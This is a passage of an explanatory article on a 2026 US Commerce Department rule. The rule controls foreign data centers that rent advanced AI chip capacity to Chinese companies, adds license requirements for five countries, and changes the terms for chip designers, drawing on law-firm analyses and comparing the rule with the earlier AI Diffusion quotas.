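The control also covers indirect access. If a start-up in Singapore rents chips in India to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the start-up's use counts as access by the Chinese company. Holland & Knight quotes a passage in which BIS extends this to a customer "providing SI models to" such a company. A broad reading could include a French developer that trains its own model on rented chips and sells it to customers that include businesses in China.

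A data center can come under the control after its chips arrive. If the Indian company had no Chinese customers when it bought its chips but signed up a large one two years later, it would then need a license itself. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers have to warn buyers of this. Chips built into a foreign-made server are still covered, because BIS ruled out the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

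### How the limit on renting compares with the old one

In 2025, BIS had planned much looser restrictions on rented computing, which covered only the training of models using at least 10^26 operations. The new control also covers running finished models, and it applies to far smaller customers. At realistic speeds, 758 H100s would take eight to 13 years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company that stayed below the new threshold could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in three to five months.

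WilmerHale called the threshold "notably low" and pointed out that the AI Diffusion Rule had exempted orders more than twice as large. That comparison is a little misleading, because the old figure limited all the chips one buyer could receive in a year, while the new threshold counts only the computing power that Chinese and other third-tier companies use. A data center without such customers can therefore be any size.

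BIS will judge license applications for data centers above the threshold case by case, whereas it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to buy the strongest chips itself.

The control appears not to cover chips installed in the United States, because it applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. BIS therefore seems to have abandoned its earlier principle of restricting such rentals abroad only if the government also restricted them at home.

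### The exemption for recommender systems

No license is needed if the data center provides computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. BIS wrote that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

ByteDance is an obvious candidate for the exemption, because it needs a lot of computing power to choose videos for TikTok's users and has been leasing data center capacity in Malaysia. But the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the definition excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. So ByteDance could not use the exempt chips for its chatbot at night,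 when fewer people are watching videos.

This is hard to check from outside because the same chips can do both jobs, and neither a shipping record nor a visit to the building would show which one they are doing. BIS would need the operator's or the customer's records.

### Customer checks and the 90-day deadline

Before shipping chips to a foreign data center, a supplier must ask how the data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies in China or another third-tier country directly or indirectly own or control any of them. The supplier must then keep the answers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This applies everywhere, so a Dutch data center operator that can buy chips without a license must still tell its supplier how it checks its customers.

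Law firms differ on what happens if the data center won't answer. A&O Shearman calls a refusal a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before going ahead, while Holland & Knight and WilmerHale write that BIS will presume the supplier knew of the forbidden use. In either case, the supplier should not ship until the data center answers. The export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

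Data centers that already had large Chinese customers before the rule came out must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The rule's text uses the word "obtain", so BIS would also have to reach its decisions by then, although A&O Shearman describes the 90 days as a window for applying. BIS had a licensing backlog in April 2026, so even an operator that applies promptly could miss the deadline.

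BIS did not define the "significant" amount of computing power that triggers this duty, but presumably means the same 12 million TPP. A more basic problem, according to WilmerHale, is that a license normally lifts a particular prohibition, and the rule does not specify which one these data centers would violate by carrying on as before.

### Whether the rentals were already illegal

BIS advised companies in 2009 that its export controls did not cover providing cloud computing capacity, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

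The new rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips instead of the service. BIS has often required licenses for goods because of what the buyer will do with them, so its authority over new shipments is fairly strong. Its authority is weaker over chips that a data center already owns, because it relies on treating a change to a forbidden use as a "transfer" within the country, even if nobody moves the chips. WilmerHale doubted that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, and noted that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill.

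Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now says this requirement always covered chips in a foreign data center if such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It told companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

By BIS's account, a supplier broke the law if it knowingly equipped a Malaysian data center in 2024 with 10,000 H100s, 6,000 of them for a Chinese cloud customer. The government could still bring a case. If the Chinese customer had rented only 4,000, the old requirement would not have applied on that ground, and the data center would just need a license by February.

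National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocked the idea that companies had been under this ban for three years without noticing. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and companies built data centers across Southeast Asia believing that renting to Chinese customers was legal. Morrison Foerster called BIS's statements about earlier projects "contestable". The 2009 and 2014 opinions help the companies' case, but they are about whether renting out computing is an export. BIS can answer that it is enforcing a condition on the original sale of the chips.

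### Five more countries

Suppliers now also need a license to send advanced chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. For shipments to these exempt buyers, suppliers file a monthly report with BIS instead. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for all five countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

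These countries have no quota, so a Malaysian company can apply to buy any number of chips. But small buyers are worse off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule. A Brazilian university now needs a license to buy even a single server, while the AI Diffusion Rule would have let it buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without one.

It is also unclear how readily BIS will approve these applications. A&O Shearman lists a presumption of approval for countries such as Saudi Arabia, but no review policy for the five.

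American cloud companies benefited greatly from this part of the rule. Under the quotas, Microsoft or Oracle would have needed BIS's approval as an operator and would still have faced a ceiling in Malaysia. They can now install any number of chips there without a license, while a Malaysian competitor or a Dutch company building in Johor has to apply for one for each order. The control on Chinese customers still applies to the American companies, so they would need a license to rent out more than 12 million TPP to those customers.

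### The United Arab Emirates

Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the destinations with a new license requirement, but BIS does not. The BIS text lists only the five countries as diversion risks.

The new rule treats the UAE separately from the five countries on its list, and the position of buyers there hasn't changed since July 2026. That month, BIS moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4 and into the favored group A:5, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. The restored 2023 requirement doesn't apply to countries in A:5, so on its own it would have let every buyer in the UAE get chips without a license, including those BIS had not approved in July. BIS therefore added a separate provision for the UAE. According to A&O Shearman, the requirement applies there only where the July rule already called for a license,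 and BIS presumes approval.

### Chip designers and factories

The rule also tightens the January 2025 controls on chip factories by narrowing the group of designers a factory can rely on to show that a chip is not a controlled AI chip. Some designers are "approved", meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has listed them after reviewing an application, a process it described in April (BIS, 2026). Others were "authorized" because they met published criteria. Designers based outside Taiwan and two groups of favored countries can no longer be authorized, so they need individual approval from BIS. Holland & Knight expected immediate disruption for unapproved designers in Israel, which has many chip designers and belongs to neither group.

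### The same order under both systems

The table compares the quotas with the current rule for a company ordering 60,000 H100 equivalents for a data center in its own country. The order comes to about 950 million TPP, or 1.2 times one country's quota.

| Buyer's country | Under the quotas | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No license, but a signed certificate filed with BIS | No license |
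| Poland | Over the quota, so only as an approved operator or if BIS had raised the quota | No license |
| Malaysia | Same as Poland | License, with no fixed ceiling |
| United Arab Emirates | Same as Poland | No license for approved buyers such as G42; for others, a license with a presumption of approval |
| China | License, with a presumption of denial | License, judged case by case up to the level of the H200, with a presumption of denial for stronger chips |

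In the first four countries, the supplier would now also need a license if the data center provided more than 12 million TPP to Chinese or other third-tier companies. Under the old rule, an approved operator could have installed 60,000 H100s in Poland or Malaysia from the second quarter of 2025.

Of the countries in the table, Poland gains the most. India, Switzerland and Portugal gain as much, because none of them is on the license list. A buyer's nationality now matters less in Europe than it did under the quotas, but more in Malaysia. Under the quotas, an American company ordering the same 60,000 chips for Malaysia would have needed about 857,000 chips worldwide to stay within the 7 percent limit for universal approval. It now needs no license.

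BIS could approve the export of 60,000 H100s to China, but it would presume denial for about 16,000 GB300s, which have the same combined TPP. The January 2026 conditions for the weaker chips, published in the Federal Register, also require the Chinese buyer to screen its own remote users.

The Biden administration wanted to keep the largest training sites in the United States and allied countries, but the new rule does little to keep them there. An Indian company could put 500,000 H100s at one site and train a model of any size for itself. BIS also deleted the control that would have required the company to get permission to send the model's weights abroad.

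### Early reactions

Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Nvidia's newest chips, though the Trump administration had allowed H200 sales to China earlier in the year.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raised questions about the choice of countries, BIS's ability to enforce the rule, and the cost of complying. The Southeast Asian countries are the easiest to explain. National Law Review pointed out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the biggest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies, as demand in China fell. Singapore was also Megaspeed's base. Brazil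 does not fit this pattern, and the best-known smuggling allegations do not involve it.

Smugglers and Chinese cloud customers could also move to countries on neither license list, such as India or the Philippines, which is next door to the four Southeast Asian countries. BIS says it can add countries, and it threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and blacklisting of the companies involved. But BIS has to notice the problem before it can act, whereas quotas would have limited the damage in each new country even before BIS noticed. Malaysia may provide some help. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

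BIS has to process license applications from about 45 countries, instead of the some 170 it would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule. It also has less information, because it dropped the twice-yearly chip counts by approved operators. The new monthly reports cover shipments to American-owned buyers, which are probably the least likely to pass chips on to China. BIS relies largely on foreign data center operators to check how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies, but a customer hiding behind a shell company would try to deceive those operators.

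That shifts much of the work to companies. The rule is 132 pages long, and Holland & Knight expected a "significant new compliance burden" for chip designers, factories, exporters, data centers and cloud providers. Large American cloud companies already have staff for this. A small operator in Thailand may find it cheaper to turn away every customer with a Chinese connection, including those well below the threshold. BIS defends the control as a "logical extension" of existing ones, since a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip should not get the same use of it by renting. That is a good reason for the aim, but companies still have to trace who owns their customers' customers.

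Companies can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies focus their comments on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Law firm alerts dated 1 December 2026 mentioned no amendments to the rule since its publication.
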